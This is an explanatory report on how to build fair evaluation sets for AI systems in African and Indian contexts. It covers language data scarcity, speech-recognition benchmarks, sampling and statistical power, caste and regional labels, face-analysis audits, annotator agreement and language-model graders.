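Afolabi and colleagues found that accuracy was generally higher in languages with more text available online. Pidgin, which resembles English, was the exception. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model in a worldwide comparison had its lowest average score in African languages, and suggested that a shortage of training text is partly responsible. The same shortage makes tests harder to build. Translation software learns from existing text, so it makes the most mistakes in the languages with the fewest tests.

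Most AI developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. The best recent figures on its African-language content come from *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria team that is building AfirkaLLM, a language model for 40 African languages. Only 0.057 percent of the archive's pages are in an African language. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and 28 of them are identified in the archive.

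Some of the missing text is in the archive under the wrong label. A language-identification tool compares a page's letters and words with patterns learned from samples, then assigns the most likely language from a fixed list. If a language is not on the list, its pages can only get a wrong label or none. Borrowed words, mixed languages and short posts also cause errors. The AfirkaLLM team gives the examples of a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English, which anyone searching the archive for Hausa or Chichewa will miss.

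Wrongly labelling pages as African-language does as much damage as missing real ones. A million pages would include about 570 in African languages. If a tool mislabelled just one in 1,000 of the others, it would add about 1,000 false pages, more than the number of real ones. The AfirkaLLM team shortlisted 892,000 pages and kept 109,062, about one in eight, after two specialised tools had agreed on the language.

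Developers may not notice these errors because the tests of the tools are too easy. *CommonLID* (2026), for which more than 80 annotators labelled lines of real web text in 109 language varieties, showed that earlier tests had overstated the tools' accuracy for many languages. The AfirkaLLM team reports that large general-purpose models scored about 24 points lower on it than specialised tools. The figure of 0.057 percent presumably depends on automatic labels too, so it is better treated as an estimate of how much text developers can find than of how much exists.

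People can increase the supply of text by suggesting websites to crawl. In one campaign described by the AfirkaLLM team, 85 contributors in 19 countries suggested 700 web addresses in 34 languages, and the next crawl gained 343,000 African-language pages. But the amount of text still varies greatly between languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the team's larger collection of 18.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while 173 of its 256 languages have fewer than a million tokens each. For most of these 173 languages, a test maker will probably have to ask speakers to write or record something new.

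### Voice of India

The largest recent effort to collect test material directly from speakers is in India. Josh Talks AI and AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, launched an evaluation platform called Voice of India on 4 August 2026. It covers speech, language models, documents in Indian scripts, safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

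The speech test came first, in April. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes 306,230 short stretches of speech, totalling 536 hours, from 36,691 people in 15 languages. Josh Talks recruited them through its online community, which has millions of users. After a language check, paid contributors held unscripted two-person conversations by phone on everyday topics. A language model drafted the topics and language experts revised them. The model was GPT-4.5 according to the paper, but Gemini 3 Pro according to Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026). The team then grouped districts into 139 regional clusters and selected speech from each in proportion to its population in the 2011 census.

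The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100 percent if a system invents enough words. Indian languages often allow several spellings of one word, and speakers mix in English, so the team accepts any valid version. For the film star Amitabh Bachchan's name alone it lists 48. These are the April error rates, in percent, for five of the 14 systems in the paper:

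| System | Hindi | Tamil | Malayalam | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 14.2 | 18.9 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 25.6 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 23.5 | not tested |
| IndicConformer | 8.2 | 19.9 | 26.0 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9 | 64.2 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 60.4 |

Bhogale and colleagues treat 20 percent as a rough limit for practical use, and none of the 14 systems stayed below it in every language.

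Recording conditions matter as well as language. GPT-4o Transcribe had a Tamil error rate of 64.2 percent here, but 18.6 percent on FLEURS, an older public test of sentences read aloud. Josh Talks attributes such gaps to developers tuning their systems to the public test. That may be part of the reason, but phone calls are also noisier than studio readings, and people speak less clearly in them. Either way, an auditor of a telephone helpline would learn little from the FLEURS score.

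The launch announcement called the platform independent, but its operators have ties to the industry they evaluate. Josh Talks AI supplies speech data for training recognition systems. AI4Bharat developed IndicConformer, one of the systems it tests. Sarvam's *India's Sovereign LLM* says that the company is building language models with AI4Bharat. Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in 12 of the 15 languages in the paper's table (the text gives 13). These ties don't show that the results are biased, and IndicConformer finished well behind Sarvam's and Google's best systems in most languages. But a regulator who relied on the ranking would want to know about them.

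### Four hard cases

Whether a translated test is good enough depends on what the audited system does. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes MMLU questions from 29 subjects in English and 15 Indian languages. The selection deliberately mixes subjects that are the same everywhere, such as anatomy and chemistry, with subjects that vary by country, such as geography and economics. For a chemistry tutor, the Hindi translations may be good enough once Hindi speakers have checked them. For a chatbot that advises people on ration cards, they are close to useless, because no American question covers the subject. Writing a test in Hindi first does not make it local to the rest of India either. KIAC's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem* describes translation tests that AI4Bharat built from sentences originally in Hindi, but a Tamil version of such a sentence is still a translation.

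Native Swahili speakers who emigrated to London may write excellent grammar and arithmetic questions for a Swahili test. But if they left Tanzania 15 years ago, they may not know which documents a clinic asks for today or how teenagers write to each other. The sensible remedy is to have current residents review the questions that depend on recent knowledge. Residents can have gaps too, since a student in Dar es Salaam may know little about fishing villages. If the system serves Tanzanians abroad, the emigrants are the local authors. Migrants are easy to forget as users, and Bhogale and colleagues found error rates of 55 to 65 percent for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu.

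A national test can mislead in a region with another dialect, even if native speakers wrote all of it. Josh Talks gives the example of a hypothetical Tamil system with an average error rate of 20 percent, which is 10 percent around Chennai and 60 to 80 percent in the far south. If everyone had a rate of either 10 or 70 percent, the average would hide the higher rate for one-sixth of speakers. Measured error rates also vary widely by district, from an average of about 4 percent in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44 percent in Mannarakkat in the south. The Hindi set has only about nine minutes of audio per district, though, so figures for single districts are rough. An auditor in Mannarakkat should use the regional results and add recordings if there are too few.

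In the last case, the test is faithful to the local culture but covers a subject the system never handles. Afolabi and colleagues built English question sets for all 54 African countries and gave them to Claude Opus 5. It answered 96 percent of the culture questions correctly and 98 percent of the politics questions, which included capitals, leaders and landmarks, but 26 percent of the questions on official statistics. A health ministry that tested a chatbot on the culture questions would approve it, and then find that it gave the wrong child-mortality rate. The statistics questions could also mislead the ministry, because the model answered them without any documents to consult, while the ministry's chatbot might look up each figure in an official table. To find out how often the chatbot is wrong, the auditor has to test the chatbot itself, with its tables connected, on questions that health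 workers ask.

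## Whom a dataset represents

A test set can have the right language and subject and still leave out the people whom a system fails. Dataset makers may call their data representative, but they use the word in different ways. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed 108 papers that presented new datasets in a special track of NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest AI conferences. In 66 of the papers, "representative" meant that a dataset covered the variety in a population, and in 15 it meant that the dataset matched the population's proportions. Some papers used both meanings, and ten gave no reason for calling their data representative.

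### Mirror, coverage and match

Imagine a country where a minority makes up 2 percent of the population. The minority is poorer than average, so it makes up 15 percent of the people who apply for a certain benefit. An auditor of the benefit office's software could build a representative test set of 1,000 people in any of these ways:

| Meaning of "representative" | Minority members in the test set | Question it suits |
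|---|---|---|
| It mirrors the population | 20 | How often would the system fail if everyone applied? |
| It covers every group equally | 500 | Does the system fail one group more often than the other? |
| It matches the people the system is used on | 150 | How often does the system fail its actual applicants? |

Gender Shades used a coverage set, which is built to include enough people from each group rather than to match a real population. About half the people in it were African and half were Nordic. That suited a comparison between groups, but the study's overall error rates don't describe any country's population.

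A dataset that mirrors a population can still be a poor basis for predictions about a minority within it. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) make this argument about HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia that developers often use to train cancer detectors. They estimate that about 5 percent of the images show darker skin, which may be close to the true share among patients in those countries. They trained five classifiers on the collection and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. When one of them, ResNet50, flagged a lesion as malignant, it was right 89.7 percent of the time on lighter skin and 48.4 percent on darker skin.

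That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The published rates imply that about 19 of the 58 darker-skin images showed malignant lesions, against at least 79 of the 107 lighter-skin images. When malignant lesions are rarer, a larger share of the classifier's flags will be wrong, even if it treats both groups identically. ResNet50 also missed more malignant lesions on darker skin (21 percent against 11 percent), but with so few cases this could be chance. A better argument for coverage is that a dataset of 1,000 people that matches the population's proportions contains only 20 members of a 2 percent minority, which is too few to test.

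### How many people an audit needs

Say a system fails 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. An auditor wants 95 percent confidence, which means a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The auditor also wants 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

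Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen confidence and power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, n is about 430.

The required sample grows quickly with the number of groups. Four caste categories, five religions and two sexes make 40 combinations, which need about 17,000 people in total. If no real gaps exist, testing all 40 groups at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each produces about two false alarms on average. An auditor who divides that risk by 40 to prevent this needs about 910 people per group, or 36,000 in all.

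A random sample must be large to include enough members of a small group. It needs about 21,500 people to include 430 members of a 2 percent minority. A statistician could reduce this to about 14,300, because the large majority sample partly makes up for a smaller minority one. But if the auditor can find minority members directly, 430 people from each group, or 860 in total, are enough.

These figures count only people to whom the error could happen. To compare how often a fraud detector misses fraud, the auditor needs 430 fraudulent claimants from each group. If 5 percent of claimants commit fraud, that means 8,600 claimants per group. Hospitals have the same problem with rare illnesses. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, had a 9 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap in simulations with 500 patients per group, and a 73 percent chance with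 8,000. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

Some groups are so small that even the most extreme result would not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. For example, a system that rejects half of all applicants has a one in 16 chance of rejecting all four members of a group by luck alone. That is about 6 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors report such a group as unresolved, because failing to find a gap doesn't show that the system is fair. They can then collect more data, merge the group with similar ones, or examine how the system reaches its decisions.

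To estimate a system's error rate for the whole population from a coverage set, the auditor also needs to weight each group's result by its share of the population. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent for the majority and 10 percent for a minority that makes up 2 percent of the population. If half the test set comes from the minority, the unweighted average is 7.5 percent, while the true rate for the population is 5.1 percent (0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 10). Survey statisticians routinely use this kind of weighting. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an American health survey that deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and young adults, and then weighted the answers to match the national population.

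### Who is on the list

A researcher draws a sample from a sampling frame, which is a list or other source of people or items, such as a census, a voter roll, a set of phone numbers or a website. People and items missing from the frame cannot enter the sample, however large it is.

A sample recruited only by phone leaves out people without phones, which can hide a system's failures. If 70 percent of adults have their own phone, and a system fails for 5 percent of them and 20 percent of other adults, its true error rate is 9.5 percent. A phone-only sample will put it at about 5 percent, and a bigger sample will only make the auditor more confident in that wrong estimate. Weighting doesn't solve this, because counting the rural women in the sample more heavily still leaves out rural women without phones. Voice of India, the speech test described above, recruited speakers from an online community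 and recorded phone calls, so its results may not hold for people who rarely go online or make phone calls.

A sampling frame built from identity records leaves out people without papers. If a welfare system relies on the same records, an auditor using that frame to test for wrongful exclusion could miss many of the people the system excludes. The auditor needs another way to find them, such as going door to door or working with a local organisation.

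An old census may include almost everyone but still distort a sample, because it has people in the wrong places and proportions. Voice of India's regional sampling relied on India's last census, held in 2011, which counts someone who has since moved from a village to a city as living in the village. If migrants were 10 percent of a city's people then and are 20 percent now, and a system fails 15 percent of migrants and 5 percent of others, the old proportions give an overall error rate of 6 percent when the true rate is 7 percent. In most of India, census takers will next go door to door between 25 January and 28 February 2027, according to *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026). In the state of Manipur, the government has postponed the count indefinitely because of violence.

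### An audit on election candidates

In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (2021), Gaurav Jain and Smriti Parsheera turned to election records for an unusually large set of faces for testing face-analysis tools in India. Candidates there submit a photograph, their age and their gender, which the Election Commission publishes. Jain and Parsheera collected 49,346 records from elections between May 2019 and November 2020. After they removed duplicates and faulty entries, 32,184 people remained, from every state and union territory (an area run by the central government). Of these, 28,646 were men, 3,524 were women and 14 were registered as third gender, a category that includes transgender people and members of the hijra community.

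They ran the photographs through tools from Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese company Face++ and the Indian company FaceX. Amazon's tool failed to find a face in 0.05 percent of the photographs, Microsoft's in 3.17 percent, or just over a thousand, and FaceX's in 865. All four tools got women's gender wrong more often than men's. Face++ labelled 14.68 percent of the women as men but made almost no mistakes on men. The gap in error rates between women and men was 9.12 percentage points for FaceX and 2.14 for Amazon.

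The tools were also bad at estimating age. Even when any estimate within ten years counted as correct, they were wrong for between 14.3 and 42.2 percent of people. Their estimates tended to be too low, which makes errors more likely for older people. FaceX had the highest error rate, perhaps partly because it returns one of a few fixed age ranges, and Jain and Parsheera had to use the midpoint.

An earlier audit found that Face++ misclassified only 2.5 percent of women in the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades. Jain and Parsheera conclude that results from other populations did not transfer to India. They also suspect that companies make narrow fixes after bad publicity. If Face++ had improved its tool mainly on faces like those in Gender Shades, the error rate for Indian women might be closer to the tool's usual performance, and women elsewhere might get similar results.

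With 3,524 women in the dataset, chance could shift their 14.68 percent error rate by only about one point. The overall error rate of about 1.6 percent is much less informative, because women were only 11 percent of the candidates. In a population that was half women, Face++ would get gender wrong about 7.3 percent of the time.

The tools could output only "male" or "female", so they were certain to misclassify all 14 third-gender candidates. Fourteen people would normally be too few to test, but evidence about a system's design can settle a question about a group that small.

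The dataset includes losing candidates, so it covers a much broader group than members of parliament. But Jain and Parsheera acknowledge that gender, caste, class and religion all influence who stands for election in India. Candidates must be at least 25, so the only younger people in the dataset are the few who filed nominations anyway. States that held their own elections in the period supplied extra candidates. The photographs are also unusually good because most follow a government standard that requires a front-facing portrait with even lighting and a plain background. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how the tools handle identity photographs, but the tools may perform worse on images from street cameras.

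In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) tested the Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ tools on clean photographs and on copies with added visual noise, which often widened the gaps between ethnic groups. One of their datasets had 1,000 faces from each of seven groups, with "Indian" as a single group. Another had 142 Indians, all from New Delhi. With 142 people, a true error rate of 10 percent could easily be measured as anything from 5 to 15 percent. Neither dataset could show whether the tools worked less well on people from, say, Nagaland, in India's north-east.

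### Balancing India's states

Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) built *IndicFairFace* to try to fill that gap. They set out to collect 7,200 faces, with 100 men and 100 women from each of India's 28 states and eight union territories. They took photographs from Wikimedia Commons, the image library behind Wikipedia, and added results from Google image searches such as "Nagaland woman face". The advertised size is 14,400 images because the published version also includes copies with altered colours.

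The team used the faces to test models in the style of OpenAI's CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a phrase. They looked at each model's 500 best matches for the phrase "an Indian person". With no regional bias, each state or territory would account for about 14 of them. In most of the models, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Gujarat and the territory of Puducherry together accounted for 220 to 250, while Nagaland, Mizoram, Sikkim and several others accounted for one to three each.

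In a second test, the models had to choose between "Indian candidate" and "foreign candidate" for faces from 11 states and territories, mostly in the north-east. One version of CLIP chose "Indian" for 87 percent of faces from Assam but only 22 percent from neighbouring Arunachal Pradesh. Mohsin and colleagues then altered the models to reduce the bias, and most scores rose to nearly 100 percent. But they describe testing only Indian faces, so a model that labelled every face Indian would also have scored 100 percent.

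The original bias is plausible and large, but the dataset is less balanced than it appears from its totals. The team found only 13 photographs of women from the territory of Dadra and Nagar Haveli and Daman and Diu, and reached 100 by flipping, rotating, cropping and recolouring them. A model that misjudges a woman's face will probably misjudge its mirror image too, so the 100 images provide little more information than the original 13. One misjudged woman could account for about eight errors in the 100 images. Every north-eastern state except Assam also had fewer than 100 original photographs of each sex, so the dataset relies most on altered copies in the places where the models seemed to do worst.

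Even with 100 different people per group, an auditor could detect only large differences between groups. By the formula above, the auditor could reliably distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of about 17 percent, but not from one of 10 percent. Combining neighbouring states would help, but it would hide differences between them. An overall score would also need weights, because Lakshadweep, which had about 64,000 people in 2011, counts as much in the dataset as Uttar Pradesh, which had nearly 200 million.

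The state labels are another problem. For Wikimedia pictures, the team's search assigned people to a state if they were born, lived, worked or studied there, or represented it in politics, so a Manipuri actor who went to university in Delhi could count as a Delhi face. For the other pictures, a search engine selected results for queries such as "Nagaland woman face" before anyone checked them. It may have favoured people who fit a stereotype, which could exaggerate the differences between states. The team also discarded pictures with too few pixels in a set range of skin colours. That range excludes very dark pixels, so the filter may have removed some dark-skinned or badly lit people.

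### Which groups to compare

*IndicFairFace* records only sex and state, so auditors cannot use it to test whether a model fails Dalits or Muslims more often. No dataset can include every category in useful numbers, and the best ones to include depend on the system being audited. Language and district matter most for a speech recogniser, while skin tone, sex, age and region are more useful for a face-recognition camera. An auditor of university admissions software needs the legal categories on which India's quotas depend, even if applicants would describe themselves differently.

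An auditor who decides to record caste still has to decide which castes to list. *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that India's 2027 census will be the first since 1931 to record everyone's caste. Censuses since independence have recorded only whether people belonged to a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, the official terms for many Dalit and Adivasi communities. *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the new form will probably have no list of castes and that census takers will record whatever people answer.

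Open answers let people describe themselves, but they can be impossible to use. In 2011, an Indian government survey asked people their caste without giving them a list to choose from. The government later told the Supreme Court that the results were too unreliable for official use, and that several hundred entries had a number or symbol in the caste column. It said a drop-down menu would have produced more consistent data (IANS, *SECC 2011 caste data unreliable, several entries had numbers, symbols*, 2026). The opposition politician Jairam Ramesh wants a list of castes for each state, like the ones Bihar and Telangana used in their own surveys.

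A list also has drawbacks, because whoever writes it decides which communities count as separate. Broad official categories are easier to test but can hide large differences. The Other Backward Classes, for example, are an administrative category containing many communities (Sharma, 2026, *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*). A practical compromise for a test set is to let people answer in their own words, keep those answers, and group them by a published rule, so that other auditors can regroup them if the rule turns out to be bad.

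### Asking people or guessing from names

Auditors often have people's names but no labels for caste or religion. Jain and Parsheera refused to guess these from surnames because one surname can belong to several castes or tribes, depending on religion and region. They also decided against using reserved constituencies to identify Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe candidates, since members of these groups can stand elsewhere too. They worried that bad labels would create a false appearance of bias or hide real bias.

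Random mistakes in group labels usually hide differences in how often a system fails each group. If a system fails 10 percent of Dalits and 5 percent of others, and surnames identify people's group correctly 80 percent of the time, a test set with equal numbers of both will show failure rates of 9 and 6 percent. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so an auditor needs about 1,200 people per group to detect it instead of 430. The same method is nearly useless for a group that also has a 10 percent failure rate but makes up only 2 percent of the population. More than nine in ten of the people labeled as members would be outsiders, and the group's measured failure rate would be about 5.4 percent.

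Asking people about their background avoids this problem. *Can you tell where in India I am from?* (2017) used photographs of volunteers who said that they and both their parents came from a northern or a southern state. It also used 1,188 faces from the internet, but the researchers were less sure of those labels. People who fear discrimination may refuse to answer or give a safer answer, and they may be the people an audit most needs to include. Recruiters from the same community can help, as can a clear promise about who will see the answers.

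Names are sometimes the right thing to test, however. If hiring software marks down applicants with surnames that sound Dalit, it can also harm applicants with those surnames who aren't Dalit. An auditor can test for this by sending in applications that differ only in surname, without knowing anyone's caste. The test shows how the software responds to names, but not how often it fails Dalits, because many Dalits have surnames that don't reveal their caste.

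### Whether labels harden divisions

Some people object to recording groups at all, because official categories can harden the divisions they describe. Once jobs or benefits depend on a category, people have reasons to organise around it and to argue over who belongs. Historians have made this argument about the caste tables in India's colonial censuses. A test set has much less influence than a census, but developers may carry its categories into new products.

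Group labels can also help someone build a system for sorting people. Mohsin and colleagues reduced bias by training classifiers to predict which Indian state a person is from by their face, then removing the information the classifiers had used. Someone else could keep the classifiers and use them to sort people. Jain and Parsheera mention research on recognising Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, as an example of work that critics say enables surveillance.

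A system can still discriminate when a dataset leaves out labels such as caste, but an auditor can't measure the result. The danger of including these labels depends heavily on what else is in the record. India's 2027 census form will ask for people's identity and phone numbers alongside their caste, whereas a test set can hold a caste label with no name or number attached. Chandramouli argues in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026) that the law should specify more clearly why and how the state collects caste data, and who may use it. Auditors can set similar limits for themselves by recording only the categories they plan to test, letting people decline to answer, and barring anyone from using the labels to train a classifier.

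## Who decides the right answers

Once auditors know which group each person belongs to, they judge whether a system has failed someone by comparing its output with a reference label, the supposedly correct answer. People usually write these labels and sometimes get them wrong. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a system that never errs will score only 95 percent. Such mistakes distort comparisons between groups mainly when they fall unevenly. If the labels are wrong for 2 percent of city residents and 12 percent of villagers, the same faultless system will seem to fail villagers six times as often.

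### A rural disadvantage that vanished

In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) set out to repeat an American audit in India. In that audit, five commercial speech recognisers had an average error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers. Mishra and Gorana recorded conversational English from 112 rural and urban high-school and college students, all of whom spoke it as a second language, and ran the recordings through recognisers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To produce the reference labels, they hired freelance transcribers whose education was similar to that of workers at Indian data-labelling firms.

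They scored the recognisers by word error rate, the measure that Voice of India also uses:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S, D and I are the numbers of words that the machine replaced, left out and added, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. The formula is reliable only if the transcriber wrote down exactly what the speaker said. Suppose a student says, "Yesterday I am going to market for buy the vegetables," and the machine gets all ten words right, but the transcriber writes, "Yesterday I was going to market to buy some vegetables." Three of the ten words differ, so the machine's error rate is 30 percent.

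Mishra and Gorana calculated the error rates three times, first using the transcripts as they arrived. For the second calculation, their team reversed the transcribers' corrections, paraphrases and cuts to what students said. For the third, they restored fillers such as "umm" and broken-off words. The recognisers did much worse on rural students when measured against the raw transcripts. The gap disappeared with the final transcripts, and all three systems' error rates came close to the 10 percent that the paper gives as the industry benchmark.

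Only the rural students' error rates improved. They had misplaced more articles, chosen more wrong prepositions and left more sentences unfinished. The urban transcribers had corrected the grammar without noting it, although they had been instructed not to.

The study is small, covers one country and tested systems that are now at least five years old. The paper doesn't give the number of rural students or a margin of error for the gap, and it reports no outside check of the team's corrections. It is good evidence that bad labels can create a disparity, but it doesn't show how often they do. It also doesn't show that recognisers work well for rural Indians in general, since students who can hold a conversation in English are a small part of the rural population.

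Newer recognisers could create the opposite problem, because many contain a language model that may itself correct a speaker's grammar. A machine that made the same three corrections as the transcriber would have an error rate of 0 percent against the corrected transcript and 30 percent against a faithful one. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tests such systems on Indian-accented English and other accents, and counts replaced, missing and added words separately to help identify words that a system has invented.

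*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out that word error rate weights all mistakes equally, even when the reference transcript is perfect. Writing "gonna" for "going to" counts as two errors, while dropping "not" from a doctor's instruction counts as one. Auditors can avoid some of these problems by deciding before transcription starts which differences matter, and by asking someone from the speakers' own district to check a sample.

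### Measuring agreement

The right answer to some test questions depends partly on who is judging. Annotators may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, a reply is rude, or a chatbot should have sent a worried mother to a distant clinic, whereas a careful listener can usually recover the words in a recording. Test makers therefore ask several annotators and measure how often they agree.

The simple percentage can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two people check 1,000 posts for scams. Each flags 20, and they have five of these in common. They agree on 97 percent of the posts, but if each had flagged 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 96.1 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

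κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two scam-checkers, kappa is (0.970 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961), or about 0.23. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of annotators. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar real case, with over 97 percent raw agreement on scams and an average kappa of 0.25. When annotators had to choose between "hate", "offensive" and "neutral", kappa was 0.50.

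Low agreement between annotators is hard to interpret. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compares agreement in several hate-speech datasets. In AfriHate, which trained native speakers labelled in 15 African languages, kappa was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili. In the Kenyan part of XtremeSpeech, it was 0.13, although local fact-checkers labelled it. *Language-Specific Gaps* attributes the low agreement to the categories, because trained local people who can't agree on whether a passage is "derogatory", "exclusionary" or "dangerous" probably don't share those distinctions. That is plausible, but *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of Setswana, notes that fatigue and scheduling can also cause disagreement. Asking annotators to explain some of their disputed labels would help separate these causes.

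High agreement between annotators doesn't always mean their labels are reliable. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, told annotators when agreement in their language was low and asked them to review their labels, without revealing which items were in dispute. Such a review removes careless mistakes, but it may tempt annotators to guess what their colleagues would say. An auditor should ask for the agreement score from before the review.

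### Local and outside annotators

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) measured how much the right answer depends on the annotators' country. They translated the captions of 300 memes and showed the memes to native speakers from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. At least five people from each country used a shared definition to decide whether each meme was hate speech, and the majority set the country's label. The American and Indian labels matched on 67 percent of the memes, the lowest figure for any pair. A filter that reproduced the American labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on 33 percent of the memes in an audit that used the Indian labels.

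Indian annotators were stricter overall, calling 60 percent of the memes hateful against 51 percent for the Americans. But the two groups disagreed on 33 percent of the memes, which implies that the Indians alone flagged about 21 percent and the Americans alone flagged about 12 percent. Making the filter more or less cautious could not fix both kinds of disagreement.

Some of this disagreement would have occurred whatever the annotators' nationalities. When Bui and colleagues drew groups of five at random from all the countries, the groups agreed 79 percent of the time. The average for pairs of countries was 74 percent, so nationality accounts for about five points of disagreement on average and 12 points between the United States and India. Seven people with ties to both countries then explained why the two had disagreed about particular memes. About 85 percent of their reasons concerned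 culture, such as social norms or history, and only 5 percent concerned language errors. However, the captions were originally in English, so the study is weaker evidence about abuse that Indians write for one another.

People from the same country don't necessarily share a view. In data cited by *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), Singaporeans agreed with one another less often than they agreed with Americans. People outside a targeted group can also misjudge how toxic a post is, in either direction. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which looked at groups in the United States, found that outsiders rated posts about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but posts about Black people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. An audit of a filter for abuse against Dalits therefore needs some annotators who are Dalits, not just annotators who are Indian.

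### Majority vote or every answer

The usual way to turn several answers into one label is a majority vote, which is good at removing random errors. If three transcribers each have an independent 10 percent chance of mishearing a word, and always mishear it as the same wrong word, the majority will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But a vote can't remove a mistake that most annotators share. For example, three urban transcribers might all have wrongly corrected the same sentence from a rural speaker.

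On contested questions, a majority vote can also discard a minority's judgments. Suppose three of nine annotators are Dalits. All three call the same 40 of 100 posts hateful, and the other six call only 20 of those hateful. A filter that removes just those 20 posts matches the majority labels perfectly but misses half of what the Dalit annotators found hateful. Tie-breaking rules also affect which answers count as right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a rule for AfriHate that labels a post "hate" when four annotators split evenly, so a filter that leaves such a post up is counted as wrong.

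The alternative is to keep every annotator's answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether this helps models learn, using HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts with three annotators each. The annotators had disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. A model trained on majority labels was right on 80 percent of the undisputed test posts and 58 percent of the disputed ones. Training instead on the share of annotators who chose each label made almost no difference. A model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators was right on slightly fewer of the disputed posts, 55 percent, but was less confident in its mistakes.

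This is a weaker case against keeping every answer than it seems. The third model averaged its 106 outputs before deciding, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide minority views. Accuracy also appears to have been measured against the majority label, so a model that had learned a minority's view would score lower for it. Auditors also have a different aim, and can use the separate answers to report how often a system fails by each group's standards.

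Muhumuza and colleagues also provide evidence that the annotators were not just careless. Annotators had highlighted the words they based their decisions on. Among pairs in which one annotator chose "hate" and the other "offensive", 58 percent had highlighted mostly the same words, which suggests that they understood the post in the same way but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hate.

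A dataset can keep every annotator's answer without treating them all as equally good. If a chatbot recommends a dose of medicine, the auditor should check it against a medical reference, whatever the annotators think, but patients should judge whether the chatbot was rude to them. Annotators on small panels also need some privacy protection. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments with three annotators per country, describes their backgrounds only by team so that readers can't identify individuals.

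### Language models as graders

Few people have time to grade thousands of chatbot answers in Yorùbá or Telugu, so test makers increasingly use a language model to grade them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that did so in several languages or in languages with little data. In 23, researchers compared the model's grades with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight papers reported no check, and three of those covered languages with little data.

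A grader that is weak in one language can hide a real disparity. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers 20 percent of the time in English and 30 percent of the time in Yorùbá. If the grader catches 95 percent of the bad English answers but only 60 percent of the bad Yorùbá ones, and never marks a good answer as bad, the measured rates will be 19 percent in English and 18 percent in Yorùbá.

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) asked five models to mark the same correct answers in different languages, 25 in all. The marks should not have depended on the language, but the average kappa across languages was only about 0.3. As in the scam example, kappa was low partly because one mark was rare. Every answer was correct, so there were few "incorrect" marks, and GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 on a set where it accepted 98 percent of the answers. On mathematics questions,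 though, the models accepted only 56 to 85 percent of the correct answers, which is poor regardless of kappa. All five models are now old.

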